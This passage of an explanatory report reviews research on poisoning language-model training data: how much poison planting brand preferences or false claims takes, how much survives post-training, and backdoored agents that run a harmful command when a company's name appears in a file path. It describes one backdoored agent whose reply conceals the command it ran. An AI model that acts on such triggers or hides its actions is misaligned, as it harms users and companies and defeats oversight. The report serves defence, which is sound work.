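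Other research finds that dilution does matter for some kinds of learning. *Hubble* (2025) compares models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on either 100 or 500 billion tokens, with and without certain inserted texts. The models memorised the inserted texts less well when the corpus was larger. Both findings can be true, because memorising a particular passage is different from learning a rule that hundreds of documents repeat. Still, *Hubble* is a reason not to assume that the constant number applies to everything a model might learn.

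The share is also still the usual measure of general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, asked how much worse a model becomes at predicting ordinary text as the poisoning rate rises. They used larger amounts of poison than most studies of attacks and no backdoor. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

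*C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. The researchers proved that under standard smoothness assumptions *a* should generally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. But in their models, *a* was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. They attribute this to rare but informative examples in the data, and support the explanation with a simplified model they could solve exactly.

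Lowering a model's general quality is a different aim from changing how it treats one company. But the contrast is useful because an organisation's name appears in some clean text, while a rare trigger appears in none and language in general makes up all of it.

### Does the number hold for a company's name?

The 250-document result comes from a rare trigger and a very simple behaviour. A company's name also appears in clean text, which may dilute the poison, so the most relevant quantity may be the poison's share of the text *about that company*:

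s = k / (k + c)

Here k is the number of poison documents that mention the company and c is the number of clean ones. For a rare trigger, c is zero and s is 100%, however large the corpus. That would help explain why extra clean data made so little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments. For a company's name, c grows as developers collect more of the web, so a fixed number of poison documents would make up a smaller share of those that mention the company. This is an inference from the design of the experiments, and the formula simplifies by treating all documents as equally influential.

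Hu and colleagues carried out the closest direct test. Their backdoored agents ran an unsafe command after reading either a rare string or a file path containing a company's name. Most of their experiments used a 0.1% poisoning rate, but they also tried fixed numbers of poisoned documents. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts, measured after all post-training.

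| Model and corpus | Name in a path, 250 documents | Name in a path, 2,500 | Rare string, 250 | Rare string, 2,500 | Rare string, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% | Not tested | 20.8% |
| 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 0% | Not tested | Not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% |

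The 250 documents had no effect whether the trigger was the company's name or the rare string, so the results don't show that the name protected the models. The attack may have failed because the behaviour was more complicated than producing gibberish, or because the backdoor had to survive post-training, which Souly and colleagues' main experiment did not require. The results do show that 250 documents are not enough for every kind of attack.

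The low-dose results are also too noisy to show whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack worked on 20.8% of prompts in the middle-sized model but on only 0.8% in the largest, where those documents were a smaller share of the corpus. That drop is consistent with dilution, but the smallest model, where the share was highest, had a rate of just 0.6%. Hu and colleagues trained each of these models only once, and even at the 0.1% poisoning rate, success rates in three otherwise identical runs of the largest model with the rare string ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

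Changing a model's preferences may have no sharp threshold. Graf and colleagues found that in their smallest model, before post-training, a 0.001% poisoning rate raised the preference for the favoured entity by 3 percentage points, and a 0.1% rate raised it by 18.6 points.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

The formula assumes that clean text weakens poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in fine-tuning where clean text strengthened it. They linked a behaviour, such as answering in German, to an ordinary first name. A model trained only on the poisoned examples never showed the behaviour. After the researchers added clean examples of the same kind of task, the model showed it on up to 72% of prompts containing the name and on none of the others.

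Their explanation is that when every example of a task is poisoned, the model can learn to associate the behaviour with either the task or the name. Adding clean examples of the task without the name teaches it to associate the behaviour with the name. The effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples, so neither their share nor their number alone was enough to predict the outcome.

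These experiments don't show that a company's news coverage would make poison about it stronger. The clean examples in the German experiment left out the poisoned name, whereas a famous company's ordinary coverage includes its name with nothing strange after it. The experiments also involved fine-tuning rather than pretraining. A suspicious batch of data can look harmless when tested on its own, so developers would need to test it together with the data they intend to train on.

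### Famous firms and obscure ones

Research on how models learn facts suggests that obscure companies may be more exposed to poisoning. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues found that models answered a question more accurately when more training documents mentioned both its subject and its answer. Removing such documents before training made the answers worse. Larger models did better on rarely mentioned subjects, but still struggled with them.

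A model is therefore likely to learn a lot about a global brand and little about Tarnbrook. Suppose a corpus contains 50 clean documents about Tarnbrook and 500,000 about the brand. If an attacker added 250 poison documents about each, they would make up 83% of the documents about Tarnbrook but only 0.05% of those about the brand. If the poison's share of the coverage matters, a small firm like Tarnbrook is far more vulnerable, and a larger corpus would help it only if it contained more clean documents about the firm.

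The difference may not be so large. The same research implies that a model may not learn much from a few documents about an obscure firm, whether they are true or false. Few existing documents would contradict an attacker's claims about Tarnbrook, but the attacker would have to supply nearly all the evidence for them. Coverage of a famous brand is also uneven, so a false claim about a new product or a minor subsidiary might be contradicted as rarely as one about Tarnbrook.

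The number of documents needed also depends on the type of attack. Honest reviews of a kettle compete directly with a false claim about its quality. They compete less directly with a backdoor that makes the model do something unrelated to kettles when it sees the name, because they don't cover that behaviour. But they still contain many examples of ordinary text following the name, which teach the model to continue normally.

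None of the poisoning experiments described here compared well-known companies with obscure ones, so it remains a plausible guess that small firms are more vulnerable. Researchers could test this by inventing several companies, giving each a different amount of clean coverage in a private training corpus, and adding the same number of poison documents about each. Repeating the experiment with a larger corpus but the same coverage of each company would show whether corpus size matters on its own.

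## Changing what a model says about a company or product

Most research on how much poisoned data an attack needs has tested attacks that make a model produce gibberish or switch languages, because a program can count those results automatically. An opinion about a company is harder to count. A model can favour a brand by recommending it, ranking it above a rival or mentioning it more often, and experiments with real brand names have measured different things.

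### Early experiments with brand names

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, tried to make a language model write negative sentences about the iPhone. They took a small model trained on Wikipedia articles and fine-tuned it on about 50,000 Reddit comments plus openly hostile statements about the phone. They then prompted it 100 times with "Apple iPhone" and judged by hand how many continuations were negative. The model began to write negative sentences only when the fine-tuning data included at least 50 hostile statements.

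In a second version, the added examples never mentioned the iPhone, so a developer searching the data for that name would have missed them. With 150 of these examples, nearly 20% of the continuations were negative.

Models that only label text were easier to corrupt. Wallace and colleagues added 50 examples naming a James Bond film to the training data of a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative. The model then labelled every negative test sentence about the film as positive.

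Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, extended this to instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions. They trained models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets and added a total of 20 to 400 poison examples to five of them, so that the models would treat any text mentioning James Bond as positive. They then tested the models on negative texts from 13 other tasks. With enough poison examples, the models with 3 and 11 billion parameters misjudged nearly all of these texts. These models, too, only labelled what other people had written, but a company that used one to sort customer complaints could miss those about the affected product.

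*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes an attack that is closer to advertising. Researchers altered between 1% and 10% of an instruction-tuning dataset so that the sample answers mentioned McDonald's. They then counted how many of a model's answers to about 15,000 new instructions contained the name. More poisoned data produced more mentions, and larger models learned the behaviour more readily. The answers stayed fluent.

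However, a poisoned model can mention a company without praising it. One such model, asked for an unpopular opinion, said that McDonald's is a terrible fast-food chain. It also listed McDonald's among Sweden's most famous companies.

The researchers repeated the test with other names and found the largest effect for a fictional brand that was unlikely to have appeared in the model's earlier training data. This fits the suspicion that obscure firms are more vulnerable than famous ones, but the evidence is weak because the researchers tried only one fictional brand and counted mentions rather than opinions.

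In all three studies, the researchers put the poison directly into fine-tuning data, which Hu and colleagues consider out of reach for people who only publish on the web. There are partial exceptions, since anyone can comment on Reddit, and Wan and colleagues note that OpenAI has trained models on prompts its users submitted. But to get 50 hostile comments into a set of 50,000, someone posting on Reddit would need a developer to happen to select them from a far larger number.

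### Planting a preference during pretraining

Zhang and colleagues tested whether pretraining data could cause the same kind of bias. They drew up 50 pairs of competing products or companies, such as Netflix and Amazon Prime Video, and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc or Mount Everest is taller. They chose at random which product or company to favour, but always favoured the wrong answer in the factual comparisons.

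Each pair had 50 questions. The team used 40 in the poison and kept 10 for testing. The poison consisted of conversations in which an assistant always took the chosen side, and it made up 0.1% of the training tokens. The team trained models of five sizes, then post-trained them with supervised fine-tuning on examples of good responses, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of responses to favour the better one.

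After both steps, the poisoned models still favoured the chosen side more than clean models did, for products as well as facts. The largest model told a user that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave false areas to match.

A user could have seen the Texas answer, but the study's overall result is based on the probabilities that the models assigned to two prepared answers.

### What a shift in likelihood means

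Suppose a shopper asks whether kettles from Tarnbrook, the invented manufacturer, last longer than those from Fenwold, an equally invented rival. The researchers prepare two replies that are identical except that the names change places. One says Tarnbrook's kettles last longer, and the other says Fenwold's do. A language model assigns a probability to any text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before:

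p(reply) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × p(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

The attack succeeds on this question if

p(Tarnbrook reply) > p(Fenwold reply)

The numbers might look like this.

| Model | Tarnbrook reply | Fenwold reply | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 in a million | 3 in a million | Fenwold |
| Poisoned | 4 in a million | 3 in a million | Tarnbrook |

The researchers count this as a success because the model's preference has flipped. Yet the poisoned model would write that exact Tarnbrook reply only four times in a million. Its other replies might favour Tarnbrook in different words, but they might also call both brands reliable, ask about the shopper's budget or suggest a third manufacturer. The measure shows which of the two replies the model is more likely to write, but not how often it would recommend Tarnbrook to a shopper.

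Researchers repeat the comparison over many questions and report a percentage. If the clean model prefers Tarnbrook on 10 questions out of 20 and the poisoned model on 14, the score rises 20 percentage points, from 50% to 70%. This does not mean that the poisoned model would advise an extra 20% of shoppers to buy from Tarnbrook.

The measure can also miss real changes. If poison takes the Tarnbrook reply from a thousand times less likely than the other to only slightly less likely, the score stays the same. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found cases like this when they trained small models on false statements about capital cities. For some countries the models still preferred the true capital, so a count of right and wrong answers would have shown no effect, but the true capital's average lead had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale.

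Even so, the measure needs no human or AI judge, and it works on models too small to write sensible buying advice. Most researchers can't afford to pretrain larger models repeatedly.

### How much survives instruction tuning

Graf and colleagues used the same approach with three pairs of companies from Zhang and colleagues' list. They tried to make models prefer Citroen to Renault, Boeing to Airbus, and Pfizer to Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions and answers that favoured the first company for reasons such as safety or cost. They used 40 as poison and kept the other 20 for testing.

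The team trained separate models for each pair, at five sizes and three poisoning rates, then instruction-tuned them on clean chat and safety examples. Clean models scored between 51% and 57% because they had slight preferences even without poisoning. The table therefore shows how many percentage points each poisoned model scored above a clean model of the same size, averaged over the three pairs.

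| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

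Before instruction tuning, poisoning shifted the largest model by 19 points at the 0.1% rate and by 11.2 points at 0.001%. Larger models shifted more than smaller ones at the lowest rate.

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining shift no longer clearly depended on the dose. In the largest model, a hundred times more poison raised the final shift only from 2.3 to 2.6 points, and the middle dose left the largest shift. With 20 test questions per pair, differences this small could be largely due to chance. The results for the largest model are consistent with a slight lasting preference or with almost none.

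The figures in the table come from poison that labelled each speaker as a user or an assistant, a format a filter could easily recognise. The researchers also tried unlabelled text, which is closer to an ordinary web comment. It changed the models about as much at first, but after instruction tuning the shift was 0.1 points in the 709-million-parameter model and −0.3 in the largest.

Poisoning at these rates also takes a lot of text. The largest model learned from roughly 52 billion tokens, so a rate of 0.1% means 52 million tokens of poison about a single pair of companies. That is about a million comments of the length Graf and colleagues used in their filtering tests. If only 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker would have to try some 800 million web pages. Even the 0.001% rate would take about 10,000 surviving comments and 8 million attempts, and this corpus is much smaller than those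 behind current commercial models. There were also only 40 different texts per pair, so at the highest rate each would have appeared some 26,000 times, and a search for repeated passages could find them.

### From likelihoods to written answers

Several newer experiments measured more than the likelihood of a prepared answer, though they tested facts rather than brands. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on statements that gave countries the wrong capital, with 1,000 statements for each. The models then preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons. The researchers also tested the effect on a decision, in which a fixed rule picked a capital from eight cities using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with the poisoned models than with models trained on true statements.

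Some of that gap comes from the game's rule, which can correct one wrong answer out of seven, but the gap also appeared in single answers. The smallest poisoned model preferred the false capital in every direct comparison. On one question that separated the true capital from the false one, however, it gave the answer that fit the false capital 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for clean models.

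Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment suggests that small effects should not be dismissed. In January 2020, Facebook posts exaggerated a police statement about the Australian bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose, but the posts claimed more than 180 arrests for arson. The researchers trained a model on passages from these posts, mixed with other text, and asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Of its 36 answers, 15 included the claim that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

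Most of the false assertions were answers to questions that didn't mention arson. The models often repeated the story without the false number. A smear against a company might likewise appear as a general impression, with no specific claim for the company to refute.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) also looked at written answers. They continued training models on text about 52 facts and varied how much of that text was false. When 10% was false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% this rose to between 27% and 33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55%. These results lend some support to the idea that accurate text about the same subject weakens poison. However, the amount of false text rose along with its share, so either could explain the increase.

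In all of these tests, the false text came late in training and made up a far larger share of the data than web poison would in pretraining. The models also had no further post-training that might have weakened the effect. The tests show that planted claims can appear in a model's written answers, but they are weak evidence of how often claims planted in pretraining would appear there.

### Why the two pretraining studies disagree

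Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences survived post-training, but Graf and colleagues found that they mostly faded. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect on the finished model. A shift of two or three points might meet that standard.

The amount of poison does not explain the rest of the difference. Both studies used a 0.1% rate, but Graf and colleagues used all of the poison on one pair of companies. Zhang and colleagues seem to have trained one set of models on all 100 pairs, judging by the number of models they list. The poison for each pair would then be about 0.001% of the training tokens, which is the lowest dose Graf and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues therefore seem to have used less poison per pair, yet they reported the more durable effect.

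Model size does not explain the difference between the two studies either. In Graf and colleagues' results, larger models lost more of the planted preference. If that trend continued, little should have remained in Zhang and colleagues' models, which had up to 7 billion parameters. The amount of training might explain it. Zhang and colleagues, who acknowledge that their models were not fully trained, used 100 billion tokens for each, so their largest had about 14 tokens per parameter, compared with 40 in Graf and colleagues' study. Models with less training might respond differently to post-training.

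The post-training recipe is a more promising explanation. The two teams used different example conversations, and only Zhang and colleagues added DPO. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, suggests that DPO can change which brands a model picks. Parikh tested three families of open models whose developers had released a version after each stage of training, to see which of two brands each version would pick. Supervised fine-tuning left the choices mostly unchanged. DPO then shifted them by 11 to 24 percentage points, typically away from a market leader and towards a more specialist brand, even though the DPO data contained almost no brand comparisons. In one family, the change appeared at a later stage when the picks were measured differently.

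Parikh's models were not poisoned, but the findings complicate both poisoning studies. Preferences from pretraining can evidently survive supervised fine-tuning, so the fading that Graf and colleagues saw is not inevitable. Graf and colleagues also stopped before DPO, when brand preferences changed most in Parikh's models. DPO might have weakened the planted preference further or restored some of it.

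Zhang and colleagues also averaged their results over 50 product pairs, while Graf and colleagues used only three, all involving very well-known companies. If a model's preference in one pair was unusually hard or easy to change, it could noticeably affect an average of three. To find out which difference between the studies matters, researchers could put the same poisoned models through both post-training recipes and ask them the same questions.

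For now, Graf and colleagues' results are somewhat better evidence of how much of the effect remains, because the team tested several doses of poisoned data and compared each model before and after tuning. Zhang and colleagues' results are better evidence of whether any of the effect survives a complete training recipe.

### Reasoning and larger models

Neither team tested a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Such a model might detect that a planted claim conflicts with other things it has learned.

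Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned models on 40,000 generated documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One claim concerned Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. The documents described strong trial results and unanimous support for approval, although the real approval was controversial and the drug was later withdrawn.

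For the reasoning test, researchers planted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, and told it to think critically about whether its knowledge was reliable. Thinking for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference, and beyond that the model only repeated itself. In one case it recalled the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, compared this with the planted figure of 450°F, and chose 450°F.

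Most of the other tests used Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters. Plausible false claims usually persisted even when a second AI model argued against them for several turns, while claims that contradicted basic science were less durable. This makes companies vulnerable, because false claims about products are usually plausible. For example, the claim that Tarnbrook's kettles break after a year contradicts nothing in physics or history.

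However, Slocum and colleagues had far more control than someone posting on the web would have. They trained finished chatbots on roughly 20 million tokens of text about one claim, with no post-training afterwards. Current reasoning models may also be better than Qwen3-32B was at questioning what they have learned.

The timing of the poison may also explain why studies seem to disagree about the effect of model size. Slocum and colleagues found that planting a claim worked better in larger models, and both instruction-tuning studies found larger models more susceptible, but Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the planted preference. In the first three studies, the poison came in the last stage of training, whereas Graf and colleagues followed it with clean instruction tuning. Larger models may learn more from any training data, including the clean examples that come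 last.

If so, a leading developer's long post-training might remove most planted preferences, but neither pretraining study came close to that scale.

### When the chatbot can search the web

Both pretraining studies tested models without web access. An audit of ordinary, unpoisoned chatbots suggests that web search does not make them rely less on preferences learned in training. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) put 80 Italian shopping questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini and Perplexity many times, with search on and off, and recorded which of 1,176 brands came up. A brand that people looked up ten times as often on Google as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred with search off, and 0.89 more with search on.

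A model's memory may influence what it searches for. On travel questions, GPT-5.5 included 45% of the most popular brands it later mentioned in its first search, before seeing any results, compared with 7% of the least popular. A model poisoned to favour a brand might likewise search for it by name and find pages that seem to confirm the choice.

The search results still affected which brands the answers named. Two answers to the same question tended to name similar brands when they came from similar searches, and 95.5% of the brand mentions in GPT-5.5's answers matched a name on at least one page it had found.

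Retrieved text can also override what a model has learned. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on factual questions they had answered correctly from memory. When given text with a wrong answer, both models stopped giving the correct one in about 56% of cases. Accurate pages might override a planted falsehood in the same way, but the study did not test this. The effect would probably be weaker for preferences, because a web page can rarely settle which product is best.

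Web search can help only if the chatbot uses it. In Monaco and colleagues' audit, Gemini searched in 44% of the calls where search was available. Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to web search and asked it to recommend a brand in 42 categories, and it answered every time without searching. On questions like these, a chatbot could repeat a preference it learned in training without reading any web page that might counter it.

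### More than one rival

The pretraining studies asked models to choose between two companies, but shoppers often ask open questions, such as which kettle to buy. A model that prefers a company to one rival may still not mention that company when answering an open question.

In Parikh's tests, the brand a model chose often depended on the question. Across 102 models, the most common answer to a request to name a running-shoe brand was Nike, but when the models had to recommend one, it was Brooks. The most common choice changed in 26 of the 42 categories when Parikh asked for a recommendation and then a final pick. The brand that a model named first from memory appeared in 83% of its lists of recommendations, but was its final pick only 31% of the time. Poisoned data that makes models more likely to name a brand might therefore get it into more lists without making it the final pick very often.

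An unfamiliar brand is also harder to promote because models can favour established brands. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested a model on sets of ten skincare products with the same specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. The model recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

The advantage was much smaller when the rivals were also real. In a second experiment, Monaco and colleagues had four models rank five product pages from 1 (best) to 5, and changed only the names on one page. That page's average rank was 3.21 under its true brand and 3.65 under an invented one. A famous competitor's name did not help significantly more than a lesser-known one. The models seemed to favour any brand they recognised, famous or not. The poisoning studies can't detect this effect because they use pairs such as Boeing and Airbus, and a model is likely to know both.

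The two-company tests are most informative about users who have already narrowed their choice. If a user asks a poisoned chatbot whether to buy a Citroen or a Renault, even a modest planted preference could affect the reply, because the chatbot has only two obvious options. The same preference might not help the attacker when a user asks for a good family car, since the chatbot could recommend a Toyota instead.

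## When an organisation's name sets off a harmful action

An agent's output can take effect before anyone reads it, whereas a shopper can ignore a chatbot's bad advice about cars. In a typical agent, a program called a harness gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use one, for example to run a command or change a file. The harness carries out the request and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kerkoporta* that the harness often has the same privileges as the user. A backdoored agent could therefore copy, alter or delete anything the user could.

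Misleading answers about Tarnbrook, the invented kettle maker, reach its customers and cost it sales. A backdoor triggered by the name "Tarnbrook" in a file path would instead cause harm mostly on the firm's own computers, and on those of customers and suppliers who keep a folder with that name.

### Insecure suggestions for one project

Schuster, Song and colleagues studied a milder version of this attack in *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), before agents were common. They poisoned code autocomplete tools to make them suggest insecure settings, but only in files from a chosen project. Code files often contain text that identifies their owner, such as a copyright notice with a company's name, and a model can learn to link that text to insecure suggestions.

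Researchers added poisoned files to the training data of a code-suggestion tool based on GPT-2, an early language model. An insecure encryption setting then became the tool's top suggestion in 49.5% of tests on the targeted projects, up from zero, and in 22.0% of tests on other projects. When the researchers tampered with the model directly, the targeting was much more precise: the rates were 73.6% on targeted projects and 0.3% on others. An attacker who could only publish code would therefore have affected many programmers outside the target, any of whom might have noticed.

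Those programmers still had to accept the suggestion, but an agent can act on its own. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes BadAgent, an early attack that made agents download malware or buy a product of the attacker's choice. The attack succeeded in more than 85% of tests, and the rate generally stayed above 90% after further training on clean data. However, half of the fine-tuning data in the main experiments was poisoned.

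Syros and colleagues reached success rates of up to 96.2% with modern coding agents. Their attacker fine-tunes a model and publishes it for others to download. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) also warns of this risk. People who only post text on the web don't have that kind of control over training.

### A company's name in a file path

Hu and colleagues were the first to show that poisoning only the pretraining data could make an agent run a harmful command. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent in three stages: training on examples of good responses, about half of them involving commands or code; DPO on safety preferences; and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could check.

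The trigger was any file path containing the name of Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. The researchers invented these paths and tested the agents on 995 realistic requests to set up software or machines, using paths that did not appear in the poisoned training data. Paths that did appear there set off the harmful action no more often, so the models had learned to react to a general pattern rather than to particular paths.

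For comparison, the team trained other models to react to a rare string of symbols. The table shows how often each attack worked after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

| Parameters | Name in a path, 32 attempts | Name in a path, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
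| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The results behind these averages varied widely between runs. With the company's name and 32 attempts, the middle-sized model's results ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, but the largest model's stayed between 87.9% and 96.7%.

A model chooses its words partly at random, so its responses to the same request can differ. The team had each model respond 32 times to every request and counted the request as a success if at least one response contained the harmful command. The one-attempt figure is the share of all responses that contained the command. For the largest model, it was about half when the trigger was the company's name.

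Hu and colleagues prefer the higher figure because an agent in real use would meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. But an employee is unlikely to make exactly the same request 32 times. If every request had the same chance *p* of producing the harmful command, the chance of seeing it at least once in 32 attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)³²

For the rare string in the largest model, *p* is 1.8%, which gives about 44%. The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a few requests and, to some extent, in the more vulnerable training runs.

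The one-attempt figure is therefore a better guide to a company's risk, because its staff would make many different requests. At the largest model's rate for the company's name, at least one of two different requests of the kind tested would produce the harmful command about three times in four.

### Why clean post-training did not remove it

Post-training revealed the backdoor rather than removing it. In the largest model, the 32-attempt success rate for the company's name averaged 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after the first stage of post-training. The two later stages made almost no difference. A pretrained model has not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Once the clean examples had taught it that format, the model could act on what it had learned from the poison.

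Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on general benchmarks and command-line tasks. They never produced the harmful command in response to a standard set of 300 command-line requests that didn't contain a trigger. Ordinary-looking prose worked better as poison than imitation transcripts of an agent at work, so a filter that looks for such transcripts would miss the more effective poison.

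### How far the result goes

The team tested the rare string on harder tasks, which probably explains some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%. The requests containing the company's name were about setting up software, where downloading and running a program can be a normal step. The team excluded such requests from the rare-string tests.

It is also unclear how closely the behaviour was tied to one company. Clean models never produced the harmful command, so the poison was the cause. But Hu and colleagues do not report testing the poisoned models on similar setup requests that named a different company. The backdoor might have affected other companies too, as the insecure code suggestions did in Schuster and colleagues' experiments. A broader backdoor would be more harmful to others, but also easier to discover.

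The researchers put the poisoned documents into the corpus themselves. At the 0.1% rate there were about 500,000 of them, judging by the number given for a lower rate. At the success rate Graf and colleagues estimated for planted comments, an attacker would have to try commenting on almost 400 million web pages to get that many into a corpus.

The team tried much smaller doses with the company's name, up to 2,500 documents, but none worked. It tested doses between 2,500 documents and the full dose only with the rare string, and only in single runs, so the number of documents needed to make a name work as a trigger is unknown.

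The tests were also simpler than real work. Each had one request and one response, whereas real agents often work through dozens of steps. The team checked whether the response contained the harmful command but did not run it. They used a second model to assess whether the commands would have worked, and 98.5% passed when the trigger was the company's name. Syros and colleagues found that coding agents took more effort to backdoor than chat models, because simple poisoning made them noticeably worse at coding.

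### Larger models and planted behaviour

In these experiments, the attack worked better on larger models. Success rose with model size even when only one attempt was counted, so the trend did not come from counting 32 attempts. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for brand preferences, which faded more in larger models after instruction tuning.

Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain a rare association better through post-training, and that clean examples can teach an agent to use tools without correcting what it has learned about the trigger. Instruction tuning may affect preferences more directly. Even if the examples never mention Boeing or Airbus, they teach the model how to answer questions and give advice, which is what the preference tests measure. If this is right, harmful actions linked to a name may survive post-training better than opinions about the company. No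 experiment has compared the two in the same models.

The measures also differ. A clean model almost never produces the harmful command, so any success has to come from the poison, and a larger model may be better at reproducing an exact command. But clean models already choose the favoured brand about half the time, and tuning can raise or lower that rate for reasons unrelated to the poison.

The two studies also differ in how much training each model received for its size. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25. This difference could partly explain the improvement they attribute to size. Graf and colleagues held the ratio constant, so a shortage of poison cannot explain the fading they saw, since their larger models received more poison but kept less of the preference.

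Research on fine-tuning has not found a consistent trend with model size either. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that a simple backdoor took hold reliably only in the smallest of three models. But Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors lasted longer in large models.

Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, because they saw no sign of the trend levelling off. This is plausible, but three small models are weak evidence about models orders of magnitude larger. Commercial developers also use far more post-training, and many add a midtraining stage, whose effect on poison is unknown.

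### Limiting what an agent can do

Companies that use agents can protect themselves without knowing anything about the training data. Whatever the trigger is, the agent must act to do damage, and the harness can restrict or check that action. This is particularly useful when the trigger is the company's own name, which the company cannot remove from its files. Hu and colleagues recommend several such defences but did not test them on their poisoned models.

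A sandbox is an environment that isolates an agent from the rest of the computer. If the sandbox also blocks connections to unfamiliar addresses, the agent cannot download a stranger's program. Some agents need the internet for their work, so their owners have to decide which addresses to allow.

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. An agent that sorts Tarnbrook's invoices needs to read and move files in one folder, but it does not need the firm's passwords or permission to install software. An agent with a backdoor could still damage the invoices, so the firm would need a backup that the agent cannot change.

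An allow-list limits the agent to approved commands or tools. This suits narrow, repetitive jobs such as sorting invoices. It is harder to use with a coding agent, which may need to run programs it has just written. An allow-list offers little protection if it includes a tool that can run any program.

The harness can also ask a person to confirm risky actions. The person needs to see the exact command, because the agent's account may leave it out. In an example from Syros and colleagues, a backdoored agent runs a harmful command alongside the search the user requested, and its final reply mentions only the search. Even then, a clerk may not understand the command, and people who receive dozens of these requests a day may start approving them without reading them. Confirmation is therefore better reserved for rare and serious actions, such as running downloaded programs or sending files outside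 the company.

An automatic classifier can screen the remaining actions before they run. But if the classifier is a language model trained on the same poisoned web text, it might also fail to recognise an action as harmful when the organisation's name appears. Fixed rules about network access and permissions do not have this weakness, which is a good reason to rely on them first.

### Insecure code that looks like normal work

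These restrictions do less against a coding agent that writes insecure software when it sees a certain name. A sandbox wouldn't block the agent from writing code, because that is its job, and the damage comes later, when the company uses the code. Hu and colleagues planted only a fixed command, and they leave open whether pretraining poison could make an agent insert flaws suited to each program it edits.

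Names in a prompt can affect the security of the code a model writes even when nobody has planted a backdoor. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks while varying the description of the customer. The model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt didn't describe the customer, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

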